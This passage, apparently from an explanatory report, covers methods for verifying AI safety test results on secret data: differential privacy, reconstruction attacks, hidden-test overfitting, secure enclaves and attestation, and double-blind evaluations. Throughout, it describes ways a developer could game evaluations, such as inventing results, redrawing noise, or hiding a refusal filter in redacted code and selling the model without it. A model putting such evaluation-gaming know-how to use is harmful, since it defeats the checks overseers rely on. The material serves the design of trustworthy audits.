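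Screening the output is the other bottleneck. *Automated Synthetic Data Validation*, by Habib, Pires and colleagues, describes software that researchers at the Census Bureau and the non-profit MITRE are developing to apply the bureau's rules automatically. One rule withholds any figure based on too few people, and any figure that would let readers work out such a figure. In the paper's example, a group has six members and a researcher wants to publish that four are men. At most two can then be women, which is below a minimum of three, so the software would withhold the number of men as well. A developer that copied this rule could use it to hide every topic with one or two compliant answers. It should therefore publish the screening rules in advance and report how many figures they removed.

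Research practice benefits too. Stanley and Totty compare writing an analysis on synthetic data, before seeing the real result, to registering a plan. Limiting the number of requests also makes p-hacking harder.

The Census Bureau has little reason to care what a researcher finds, but a developer has a stake in the results of a script it runs on its own safety data. It could run the script on an altered table or make up the answer. If it committed to the table at the time of the test, a trusted reviewer could open the commitment and run the script again, but the public would still have to rely on that reviewer.

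### A search of a hidden training set

EleutherAI and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for working with private data, have tried this arrangement with an AI training dataset. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes the demonstration. EleutherAI played the developer, and an outside evaluator wanted to know whether the data covered certain biological agents. The evaluator received mock data in the same format and used it to write and test a search program. EleutherAI then read and approved the code, ran it on more than 200,000 real documents that the evaluator never saw, and inspected the results before releasing a summary.

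The agents were the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). They are harmless or fairly common, and were chosen as proxies for more dangerous pathogens. UK AISI supplied a non-public set of documents with a lot of information about these agents, and EleutherAI mixed the documents with ordinary web text. The program used TF-IDF, a method that ranks a document highly if it often uses a word that is rare in the rest of the collection.

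Because the organisers knew which documents were relevant, they could measure how well the search worked. Precision is the share of returned documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search found. EleutherAI reports these results:

| Search term | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| RSV | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| influenza | 0.21 | 0.57 |

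Generalising from a proxy is risky because, even with a simple word search, the result for one agent was a poor guide to the others. OpenMined suggests that the search worked best for "subtilis" because that name has few variants. The recall figures mean that an empty result wouldn't prove a dataset clean. In a real audit nobody would have a list of the relevant documents, so OpenMined advises evaluators to measure the accuracy of their search on other data first.

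An evaluator could use the same method to look for contamination by searching the training data for the 600 requests. But the developer reads the code before running it, so the search would reveal the secret requests. OpenMined also leaves to future work the important problem of how the evaluator can be sure that the developer ran the approved code on the promised data.

### Adding noise to the count

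Screening by hand is slow and depends on judgement. Differential privacy replaces the judgement with a rule for how much random noise to add to a published statistic. Let *X* and *X*′ be any two datasets that differ in one record, and let *M* be the procedure that calculates a statistic and adds the noise. The procedure satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every set *S* of possible outputs,

*P*(*M*(*X*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × *P*(*M*(*X*′) ∈ *S*)

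With ε = 0.5, *e*<sup>ε</sup> is about 1.65, so including or leaving out one person's record can make any output at most 1.65 times as likely. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy and needs more noise. Barrientos, Williams and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Feasibility Study of Differentially Private Summary Statistics and Regression Analyses* that this privacy guarantee is a property of the procedure, not of the data it produces.

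The amount of noise also depends on the statistic's sensitivity, the most that one record can change the statistic. For a count, the sensitivity is 1. The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero. For a count, the noise exceeds *t* in either direction with probability *e*<sup>−ε*t*</sup>.

Suppose that the 600 requests came from real users, and that the developer publishes a noisy count in place of the exact 12. It chooses ε = 0.5. To find the range that contains the noise 95% of the time, set the chance of exceeding it to 5%:

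*e*<sup>−0.5*t*</sup> = 0.05, so *t* = ln(20) / 0.5 ≈ 6.0

The published count will therefore be within about 6 of the true count 95% of the time. On 600 requests, that is one percentage point. If the developer publishes 12, the true count could plausibly be from 6 to 18, and a count of 18 would not meet the 3% limit.

The noise can cause a wrong decision in either direction. A model with a true count of 15, or 2.5%, has an 11% chance of appearing to fail because its published count is 18 or more. A model with a true count of 21, or 3.5%, has the same chance of appearing to pass.

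A larger test would reduce the problem, because the noise in a count doesn't grow with the number of records. On 6,000 requests, the same noise would amount to 0.1 percentage points. With 600 requests, the developer could raise ε to 2, which narrows the range to about 1.5 counts but lets one record make an output up to 7.4 times as likely. A compliance rate is a very simple statistic. Barrientos and colleagues tested several methods on tax and survey data and found them practical for simple statistics but poor for regressions and their confidence intervals.

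Noise on this scale would not hide a dangerous pattern. If the model complied with 11 of 40 requests about one kind of weapon, the noisy count would probably be between 5 and 17, which would still be a far higher rate than for other topics. Differential privacy protects the people behind individual records, so a developer that wants to hide such a weakness from attackers needs another method.

Adding noise also gives the developer a new way to cheat. A developer with a true count of 21 could draw the noise ten times and publish the most favourable result, with a 69% chance that at least one draw gives a count below 18. The noise can't come from a public randomness beacon, because anyone could then subtract it and recover the true count. A trusted reviewer would have to watch the draw, or the developer would have to prove in some other way that it drew only once. NIST has published advice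 on evaluating the privacy guarantee in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

### The privacy budget

Each further answer about the same records reveals a little more about them, and the values of ε for all the answers add up. The privacy budget is the largest total the developer will allow.

Twenty questions at ε = 0.5 each add up to a total ε of 10, and *e*<sup>10</sup> is about 22,000, which is hardly any protection. If the developer kept the total at 0.5 and divided it equally among the 20 questions, each would get 0.025. The noise would then range up to about 120 counts in either direction, which makes the results useless for a test with 12 compliant answers.

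Questions about separate groups of records use less of the privacy budget. If the 600 requests cover six topics with 100 each, the developer can publish a noisy count for every topic at ε = 0.5 and use only 0.5 in total, because each record affects only one count. But in a group of 100, noise of 6 shifts the measured rate by six percentage points.

Without a budget, an outsider could ask the same question many times and average the answers. At ε = 0.5, the noise in one answer has a standard deviation of about 2.8. Averaging 100 answers reduces that to 0.28, so rounding the average would usually give the exact count. A server can return the same noisy answer whenever it gets the same question, but an outsider may be able to get new noise by rewording the question.

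Asking many different questions can reveal whole records. Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, attacked Diffix, a commercial system that let analysts ask unlimited counting questions about a confidential database and added noise to every answer. Its maker, Aircloak, had offered prizes for successful attacks. They already knew the client numbers in a table of bank loans and wanted to find out which loans had a particular status.

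Researchers asked 3,500 questions, each of which counted the loans with a given status in a different, roughly random subset of clients. The answers contained noise with a standard deviation of 4. The researchers treated each loan's status as an unknown value between 0 and 1, and had a computer find the values that fitted all the noisy answers with the smallest total error. Rounding these values to 0 or 1 recovered the status of every loan. They repeated the attack on three other groups, the largest with 142 loans, again without error. In simulations, the calculation took a laptop less than four seconds. Aircloak later said it had fixed the weakness.

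At ε = 0.5 per question, 3,500 questions would cost 1,750, so any sensible budget would have run out long before the end.

A similar attack could work on an evaluation package with public grades and sealed topics. An outsider might ask thousands of questions of the form "how many of these 300 rows concern this pathogen?" and use the answers to reconstruct the topic column. Matching that column with the public grades would show which topics the model is weakest on.

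Publishing a few totals doesn't carry this risk. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) stresses that many different databases can be consistent with the same published statistics. For example, 12 compliant answers can be placed among 600 rows in about 4 × 10²⁴ ways, and the total alone doesn't make any of them more likely than the others. The risk comes from large numbers of overlapping questions. The developer should log all of these questions, since several outsiders could pool their answers.

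### Wearing out a hidden test

Repeated answers can also spoil a test when nobody's privacy is at stake. Suppose an evaluator keeps the 600 prompts secret but tells the developer the score of every version it submits. The developer keeps only the changes that lower the count. Some of these make the model safer, but others only happen to suit the 600 prompts. After enough rounds, the score no longer predicts how the model will respond to new requests, even though the developer has never seen the prompts. By 2024, the organisers of ARC-AGI had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026).

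*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes giving developers less feedback. Its method releases a new score, rounded, only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, a developer whose best count was 12 would see the same score until a version's count fell to five or fewer. Small changes due to luck therefore don't improve the reported score. In the worst case, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the Ladder's error grows more slowly than the logarithm of that number.

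This protection is weaker when a test reports several scores, as safety tests often do for different types of harm. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that more submissions can then count as an improvement on at least one score, and each one that does brings new feedback. If the number of scores is fixed, the test needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But if the number of scores also grows, even logarithmically, the test may have to grow with the square root of the number of submissions, so that four times as many submissions need twice as many prompts.

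They also attacked saved results from four language model benchmarks. Each submission was a random rule for sending some questions to one model and the rest to another, and the attack combined these rules by majority vote. They split each test in two, using one part for feedback and holding back the other. When the feedback included only new record overall scores, the final entry ranked first on the feedback part but not on the held-back part in an average of 49% of trials. This rose to 95% when the feedback also included a submission's task scores if no earlier submission had matched them on every task.

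The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Experience so far is fairly reassuring. They cite a study of more than 100 machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on newly collected versions of two famous image tests, but attributes most of the drop to differences between the old and new images.

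An evaluator that scores a few finished versions of a model and then replaces the prompts can report results by topic without much risk. If a developer can query the evaluator's automated service thousands of times during training, the evaluator should return only a rounded total and keep a second set of prompts for the score it publishes.

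## Secure enclaves: proving which code ran on hidden data

When a developer runs an outsider's script on sealed records, the outsider can't tell whether the developer used that script or those records. A secure enclave, a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents the computer's owner cannot read, can provide the missing evidence. The chip signs an attestation, a statement that identifies the software in the enclave, so the outsider can check, without seeing the data, which code handled it.

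### From the chip to the signed statement

The protection begins in the factory, where the manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the manufacturer fuses the keys onto Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) for AI. When the H100 starts, it checks the signature on its firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip.

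The hardware encrypts an enclave's memory while it runs. The keys never reach the operating system or the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine among several customers, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. Older enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, protect a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. This suits AI because ordinary model-serving software can run inside the virtual machine with few changes. Intel plans to drop SGX in favour of TDX, according to *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* in Tom's Hardware.

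As the software loads, the system hashes it to produce a measurement. If there are several layers, such as an operating system and a harness, it can add each one to a running value *r*:

*r*<sub>new</sub> = *H*(*r*<sub>old</sub>, *H*(layer))

The final value depends on every layer and the order in which they load, so a harness that loads last cannot undo the change that an altered operating system makes to that value.

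The initial measurement covers only what is in the enclave at the start, and model weights are usually loaded later. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes how to include them. The serving program, which the system has already measured, hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the hash to the attestation. An outsider who has checked the program's code can then rely on the reported hash.

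Before sending anything secret, an evaluator checks the enclave like this:

1. The evaluator sends a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
2. The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a statement that contains the measurement, the nonce and the enclave's public key.
3. The evaluator makes the three checks that Bicakci lists. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, the measurement must match the expected one, and the nonce must be the one just sent.
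4. If all three checks succeed, the evaluator encrypts the prompts so that only this enclave can read them. The developer makes the same checks before sending the weights.

Without the nonce, a dishonest host could change the software and replay an attestation from before the change. If the attestation didn't include the public key, the host could forward a genuine one with its own key and read everything that arrived. A published test result doesn't need a nonce because, as Imamura explains, it records a finished calculation, not the present state of a machine.

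A large model also needs GPUs, so the protection has to extend to them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a system that encrypts traffic between the main processor and the GPUs, and between GPUs. The verifier checks an Intel attestation and an Nvidia attestation together, and the GPU releases its session keys only if the whole chain is valid.

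### Why a measurement needs a reproducible build

A measurement is only a hash, so an outsider needs to know which program it belongs to. If the source code is public, the outsider can read it, compile it and check that the resulting program's hash matches the measurement. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same program, bit for bit. Otherwise even an honest developer's measurement won't match. If the program is secret, Imamura notes, the outsider learns only that "something with this digest is running" and has to trust the developer about the rest.

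Outsiders cannot verify which code runs in most enclave software. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 deployments on Intel and AMD hardware. For 88 of them, the developers had not published the source code, a reference measurement to compare it with, or both. The researchers tried to rebuild the other 27 and matched the published measurement for seven. With the developers' help, they matched ten in total, which left 91% of the 115 deployments unverifiable.

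Builds often failed to match for mundane reasons. Microsoft's CCF, a framework for confidential applications, gave the right measurement only when the researchers built it in a folder with the same name as Microsoft's. Enclave versions of two popular server programs generated a new certificate during each build, so no two builds could match. The developers of Secret Network, a blockchain platform, signed its production enclave with a key they keep private, so nobody else can reproduce it. Users can read the published code but can't confirm that the network runs it. The platform's newer AMD version does build reproducibly.

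Build systems designed for reproducibility, such as Nix, help. Among non-academic projects, the success rate was 42.9% for those that used one and 5.3% for those that didn't specify a build system, though the first group had only seven projects. Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 developers of SGX software, and only one said that reproducibility was a priority.

*Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) notes that the usual build process for AWS Nitro, Amazon's enclave service, is generally not reproducible. It fixes this by identifying every outside component by its hash, so that a newer version can't be substituted unnoticed. An evaluator writing a new harness could do this from the start.

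A developer that wants to keep its source secret can build the program inside an enclave. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a system that records the source version, components, build tools and hash of the finished program, and puts a hash of this record in the attestation. The building enclave is itself reproducible, so outsiders can check it without seeing the source. This proves which source produced the program, but not what the source does. Imamura therefore proposes having another public program examine the same source inside an enclave and sign its findings. The prototype runs a standard security scanner on Python code.

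### The Attestable Audits protocol

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) combines these parts into a protocol for AI safety tests. The developer keeps the weights secret, and the evaluator shares the test code and prompts only with a regulator. The enclave protects both sides' secrets, and outsiders see hashes and a score.

The protocol begins with an optional preparation stage, because some enclaves have too little memory for a full model. The developer checks the enclave's attestation, then encrypts the model *M* and sends it to the enclave. The enclave quantises *M*, storing each weight with fewer bits, to produce a smaller version, *M*<sub>q</sub>. It hashes both versions, encrypts *M*<sub>q</sub> and returns it to the developer, and publishes an attestation that links the two hashes. Anyone can then confirm that *M*<sub>q</sub> came from *M*, although this doesn't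 show that the two behave alike.

For the audit, a fresh enclave starts and publishes a new key with its attestation. The developer sends in *M*<sub>q</sub>, and the evaluator sends in the audit code and the dataset. The enclave runs the code and model in a sandbox, a restricted area from which they can't tamper with the enclave's own software or its earlier measurements. The audit code outputs one aggregated result, *R*. The enclave then publishes a signed record of the form

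(*H*(*M*<sub>q</sub>), *H*(audit code and dataset), *R*)

in a transparency log, and shuts down. An implementer should check that *R* is inside the signed part. The paper's text describes the record as binding the result, but its pseudocode signs only the two hashes and publishes *R* next to them. Taken literally, that would let someone attach a different score to a genuine attestation.

The last stage guards against a developer testing a cautious model and selling a more permissive one. A third enclave downloads the earlier records from the log and includes them in its own attestation. When the developer loads a model, the enclave hashes it and stops if the hash doesn't match the records. A customer checks the attestation, sends an encrypted prompt, and receives the answer with a signed record of the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. If the answer is dangerous, the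 customer can prove to a regulator that it came from the audited model.

This last stage requires the developer to serve its customers from enclaves. The model's hash also doesn't cover everything that affects an answer. If the audited system filtered hazardous requests and the product doesn't, the weights will still match. The measured software in both enclaves therefore needs to include the filter, the standing instructions to the model and the length limit.

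### The prototype and its costs

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro with Llama-3.1-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model, quantised to four bits per weight. Nitro enclaves could not use a GPU, so the model ran on four CPU cores. The team sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which measured multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU), the similarity of summaries to a reference text, and how often the model gave a toxic reply to a user's message. The results below compare the enclave with four CPU cores outside an enclave and with a GPU running the model at 16 bits.

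| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor. It was only 10% slower, but it needed a machine that cost twice as much per hour, because part of the machine has to stay outside the enclave. The paper's summary gives the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but in the paper's table that is the ratio for the ordinary processor ($2.61 to $0.12). The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

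Even that is affordable for a small test. If the 600 answers in the invented example averaged 1,000 tokens, the enclave would take just under four days to generate them and cost about $35, while the GPU would take 50 minutes and cost 72 cents. Memory is a greater obstacle because the most capable models are far too large for such an enclave.

Quantisation also makes the result harder to interpret. In a separate comparison outside enclaves, the 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit versions gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic replies to 500 prompts. Schnabl and colleagues suggest quantisation may have little effect on toxicity. But chance alone gives a count of 12 a standard deviation of about 3.4, so 500 prompts can't rule out a difference of several replies. In the invented example, six more compliant answers would break the developer's limit, so the developer should audit the version it sells.

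### What GPU enclaves cost now

Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU version to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold. Measured overheads are now much lower. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) found that H100s lost 4% to 8% of their throughput in confidential mode, and less as batches and inputs grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the newer H200 with the model used in the prototype. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives an overhead of less than 7% for a Llama model with eight billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion.

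Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), of Mozilla's Anonym, report a larger slowdown in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They tested a single H100 on Google's cloud. With requests arriving at a fixed rate, the GPU produced 17.7% more tokens per second without protection than with it for a 7-billion-parameter model and 21.1% more for a 30-billion-parameter one. The researchers recommend reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity. The larger model slowed down more, which conflicts with the survey, but they caution that other settings may explain the difference.

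Software settings can affect the speed of confidential computing more than the hardware does. Asad and Grunseid switched the protection on and off on one machine with eight B200s, a newer Nvidia GPU. Serving a model confidentially reduced throughput by about 1% to 3% when they configured it well, but by 30% to 40% with standard software. Much of the slowdown came from the encrypted channel that carries commands to the GPU, where each command took about 12 microseconds longer. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per token-generating step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long when the software sent the commands separately, and 1.04 times as long when it sent them as one bundle. For training on all eight GPUs, the reduction in throughput was 10% to 13%.

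Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which also developed Kettle, so they have an interest in reporting low figures. Their paired measurements are still the most direct comparison and show that an enclave can now span several GPUs. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* called the lack of multi-GPU support the main limitation. The new tests included a model with 229 billion parameters. They did not test models spread over several machines or whether the protection would withstand an attack.

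Any of these overheads would add little to the cost of 600 requests. Even at 21.1%, a GPU bill of 72 cents would rise to about 87 cents if the hourly price stayed the same. The main expense is the engineering needed to make the harness reproducible and run it in an enclave.

### What an outsider still has to trust

An attestation is only as reliable as the manufacturer's key. A chip maker that kept copies of the secret keys, or certified a fake one, could sign an attestation for an enclave that never existed. With AWS Nitro, Amazon is both the hardware vendor and the cloud host. Imamura adds that Nitro's isolation depends on the hypervisor, so the prototype relies on Amazon for almost everything except the audit itself.

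Outsiders also have to trust the firmware, because it enforces the isolation. On August 11, 2026, Intel (2026) released fixes for high-severity flaws in the TDX module that could expose information or give an attacker extra privileges. When a chip maker stops trusting a faulty version, attestations from that version no longer pass verification. Imamura says the owner then has to update the machine and run the calculation again. A developer with an affected record of 12 out of 600 would need the same model and prompts for the new run, so it should keep both for as long as it relies on the result. Even with both, the new run might not give exactly 12 again.

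The cloud host has to guard the machine physically, because researchers have published physical attacks that defeat the protection of current enclaves and forge attestations. AMD (2025) replied in October that physical attacks are outside what SEV-SNP is meant to prevent and that it planned no fixes. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) likewise left the company's earlier "out of scope" position unchanged. AMD has sometimes issued fixes anyway. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* provided firmware updates against another attack that requires physical access, which AMD also considered out of scope.

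These replies weaken the earlier claim in *Attestable Audits* that its design keeps out physical attackers. They matter most when a developer runs the enclave in its own building, since it then has both a motive to forge a good score and access to the machine. Imamura recommends a host with nothing to gain from cheating either side, such as a cloud company with tightly guarded data centres. A cloud company that has invested in the developer or sells its models would not be neutral.

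An outsider also has to trust the audit code, because an enclave runs faulty code just as it runs correct code. EleutherAI's harness, which marked correct solutions wrong, would have given the same scores in an enclave, with a valid attestation. *Attestable Audits* allows the audit code to stay secret, in which case the public can see its hash but can't check the code for such faults. Dividing the code into public and sealed parts, as in an evaluation package, would be better. Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust the hardware, but they take much more computation and don't fix faults in the audit code.

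### Using chips from several vendors

An evaluator can reduce its dependence on one manufacturer by repeating the test on chips from several. Schnabl and colleagues point out that each outsider can then choose which attestation to trust. If the results agree, an attacker would have to break every vendor's enclave to fake them all. But every enclave also holds the weights and prompts during its test, so an attacker could steal them by breaking just one.

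Suppose that each vendor's enclave has a probability *q* of being broken, independently of the others, and that the evaluator uses *k* vendors. Then

*P*(someone can forge every attestation) = *q*<sup>*k*</sup>

*P*(someone can steal the secrets) = 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If *q* = 5%, the chance of a complete forgery and the chance of a leak are both 5% with one vendor. With three vendors, the chance of a complete forgery falls to about 1 in 8,000, but the chance of a leak rises to 14%.

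The gain in integrity is probably smaller, because failures are not independent. In October 2025, Intel and AMD responded to research on weaknesses that affected both companies' chips. Runs on different chips may also give slightly different counts, so the parties again need to agree on a tolerance.

A single well-guarded host may be better for a developer whose weights are worth far more than one test result. Using several vendors makes more sense when the weights are already public and the prompts are not very hazardous, because a leak would do less damage.

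### The 12 of 600 in an enclave

Suppose the developer in the invented example repeats its test in a GPU enclave at a neutral cloud company. It publishes the harness with a reproducible build and loads the weights and the 600 prompts encrypted. The grader has to run inside the enclave too. If the harness sent answers to another company's grading service, the hazardous text would leave the enclave, and the attestation wouldn't show which model had graded it. When the test ends, the enclave signs a record containing the hashes of the model, prompts, grader and settings, the measurement of the harness, and the result of 12 out of 600.

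Unlike a package of hashed files, this record lets an outsider rule out invented transcripts. The developer can't obtain it unless the stated code ran on a model and prompts with those hashes, or someone broke the enclave. The five checks come out as follows:

| Check | Does the enclave meet it? |
|---|---|
| Integrity | Yes for the model, prompts and code. The transcripts are covered only if the enclave also signs a commitment to them. |
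| Recomputation | Yes, if the counting code is public. The outsider doesn't see the 600 grades but knows which program added them up. |
| Re-scoring | No. The transcripts disappear when the enclave shuts down, unless the code first saves them in encrypted form for a second grader. |
| Re-running | Not by a single run. If the developer agrees to another, matching hashes show that it used the same model and prompts. |
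| Validity | No. The prompts may be too easy, or the model may have trained on them. |

Saving the transcripts makes re-scoring possible, but they must then be kept secret too. The developer could encrypt them so that only a named reviewer, or only another enclave running an approved grader, can open them.

An enclave also doesn't prevent selective reporting. Imamura advises those who rely on such records to specify the tests they require rather than accept whichever certificates the developer presents. The harness could also be designed to decrypt the prompts only after it receives a receipt showing that the run is in a public register.

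A register still can't show practice runs on an ordinary machine, so a separate evaluator should hold the prompts. If the evaluator sends them only to an enclave that passes its checks, it can count the runs itself.

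## Double-blind evaluations: hiding prompts and weights from each other

In a double-blind evaluation, the developer never sees the evaluator's prompts and the evaluator never sees the developer's weights. *TRUCE* (2024) proposed using secure enclaves for this. Attestation lets each side check which programs the enclave has loaded, but that helps only if both sides know what those programs do.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could agree on a short public program that reads two numbers, says which is larger and deletes both. Each would check the enclave's attestation and then send in a balance. This works because the only secrets are the two numbers. In a safety evaluation, the developer also has to supply the code that runs the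 model, and the evaluator often supplies its own grading code. The developer's code can reveal the model's architecture, and the grading code can reveal what the evaluator is looking for. But if the developer hides its code, the evaluator can't be sure that the code won't copy the evaluator's 600 prompts to the developer's servers.

### Redacted code

Any program can be broken down into functions too elementary to be secret. A language model mostly adds and multiplies large tables of numbers, operations that developers can take from public libraries such as PyTorch. The secret is how a developer combines these operations. Trask and colleagues therefore let the developer show most of its code and redact the sensitive lines, provided that the hidden lines call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

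In an invented example, the evaluator might see this:

```
def answer(prompt):
    x = embed(prompt)
    [214 hidden lines, calling only: add, multiply, compare]
    return decode(x)
```

A program called syft-restrict checks the hidden lines against the list and gives the evaluator a signed confirmation. The evaluator can redact its grading code under the same rule, but its list also excludes functions that could expose the developer's secrets.

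The list limits where data can go but not what the hidden lines calculate. Additions and comparisons are enough to build a filter that refuses anything resembling a hazardous request. A developer could hide such a filter in the 214 lines, pass the test, and then sell the model without the filter. To detect this, the evaluator could take some hazardous prompts that are already public, send them to both the enclave and the commercial product, and compare how often each refuses.

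### The seven steps

PySyft, open-source software from OpenMined, handles the uploads and approvals. The procedure goes as follows:

1. The developer gathers its weights and the code that runs the model, the evaluator gathers its prompts and evaluation code, and the two confirm that they want to work together.
2. One side starts a GPU enclave, perhaps at a cloud company, and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
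3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
4. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock model or mock test for the other to develop against. For ordinary prompts and answers, it is enough to name a standard interface.
5. Each side uploads its private material and its code, with or without redactions.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, including the confirmation from syft-restrict, and approves or rejects it.
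7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to one side or both, as they agreed beforehand.

A host that could see how the test was going could switch off the enclave during bad runs and report only the good ones. A developer that hosts the enclave can't see the answers, so it has little basis for stopping a bad run. An evaluator that receives the answers as they arrive could stop one, which is another reason to register runs in advance.

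### The 2024 rehearsal

OpenMined tried an early version of this procedure in 2024 with Anthropic and UK AISI. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, in place of UK AISI's confidential tests. The enclave ran on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud, and both sides approved all the code. The researcher who wrote the evaluation could see the model's full architecture, so the trial did not test redaction.

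With everyone on the same call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which only 1 minute and 11 seconds was spent moving the files, running the code and returning the result. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) gives a looser figure of under two hours for the evaluation. It describes the main achievement as giving a government body and an AI company the ability to each approve or refuse every computation. Because both the model and the data were public, neither side had to trust the enclave with a real secret. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the rehearsal therefore did not reach its central goal.

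### Testing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

The first tests with real secrets came in 2026. On August 27, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had used this method to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model that Google had released the year before. The model ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud, inside a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX.

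The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the non-profit behind *Frontier AI Auditing*, ran one test using prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons keeps some prompts in reserve, and no model had processed the ones AVERI used. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

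In AVERI's test, the partners had access to the following:

| | Google | AVERI | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | No | No |
| Prompts | No | Yes | No |
| Model's answers | No | Yes | No |
| Code that runs the model | Yes | In part | No |
| Findings | A confidential report | Yes | No |

OpenMined says that the Singapore institute could not see the model's weights, and that Google DeepMind could not see the institute's prompts or the model's responses.

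AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers, and had its own staff grade them. Because the grading happened outside the enclave, the attestation does not show whether the grades were right. MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and a few small-scale figures. Such a report can reveal part of a test if it describes the kind of request that got past the model's safeguards.

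Neither test produced a public safety score. AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, said AVERI took no payment for the work, according to MINT Research. AVERI refuses cash from the leading AI companies but accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's.

### Where the evaluators had to trust Google

Trask and colleagues describe three ways in which the pilot fell short of their design.

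Some of Google's own functions stayed in the code. Running the model entirely on functions from public libraries would have taken too much engineering, so "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". The list of permitted functions is meant to let an evaluator approve code it can't read, but it didn't cover all of the code. AVERI knew this and accepted that it had to rely on Google and the rest of the enclave's software to keep the prompts from leaving.

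Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system and get the same hash, because each build includes private signing keys. The source is public, Google publishes reference values for comparison, and outsiders have validated the build process. But under the method the paper describes, third parties should be able to rebuild every layer above the chip maker's firmware.

Finally, Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. The paper's security argument assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker won't collude against the user. That is reasonable when the cloud company has no stake in the test, but here Google also owned the model. Imamura's advice to use a neutral host therefore applies here.

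Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This holds as long as Google's uninspected code, operating system and attestation service did what Google says they did. The pilot was still a large improvement on an ordinary test through the developer's interface. The enclave protects well against prompts reaching the training data by accident, but much less well against Google deliberately trying to read them.

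### What readers outside the partnership can check

Readers can inspect PySyft's source code and the public parts of Google's system to judge whether the method makes sense, but they can't check what happened in the two tests. The technical report doesn't include a score, the number of prompts, a signed attestation, or hashes of the model, prompts or answers. Of its 30 authors, 15 list Google as an affiliation, and the rest belong to the partner organisations. Evidence that the evaluators found the arrangement acceptable comes from the evaluators themselves.

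The partners could publish an attested record of the run, as in *Attestable Audits*, to let outsiders rely on a result such as 12 of 600. If the grading happens outside the enclave, the evaluator would also have to sign its 600 grades, and the enclave would have to commit to the answers so that a trusted reviewer could check them. None of the seven steps shows that customers get the tested version.

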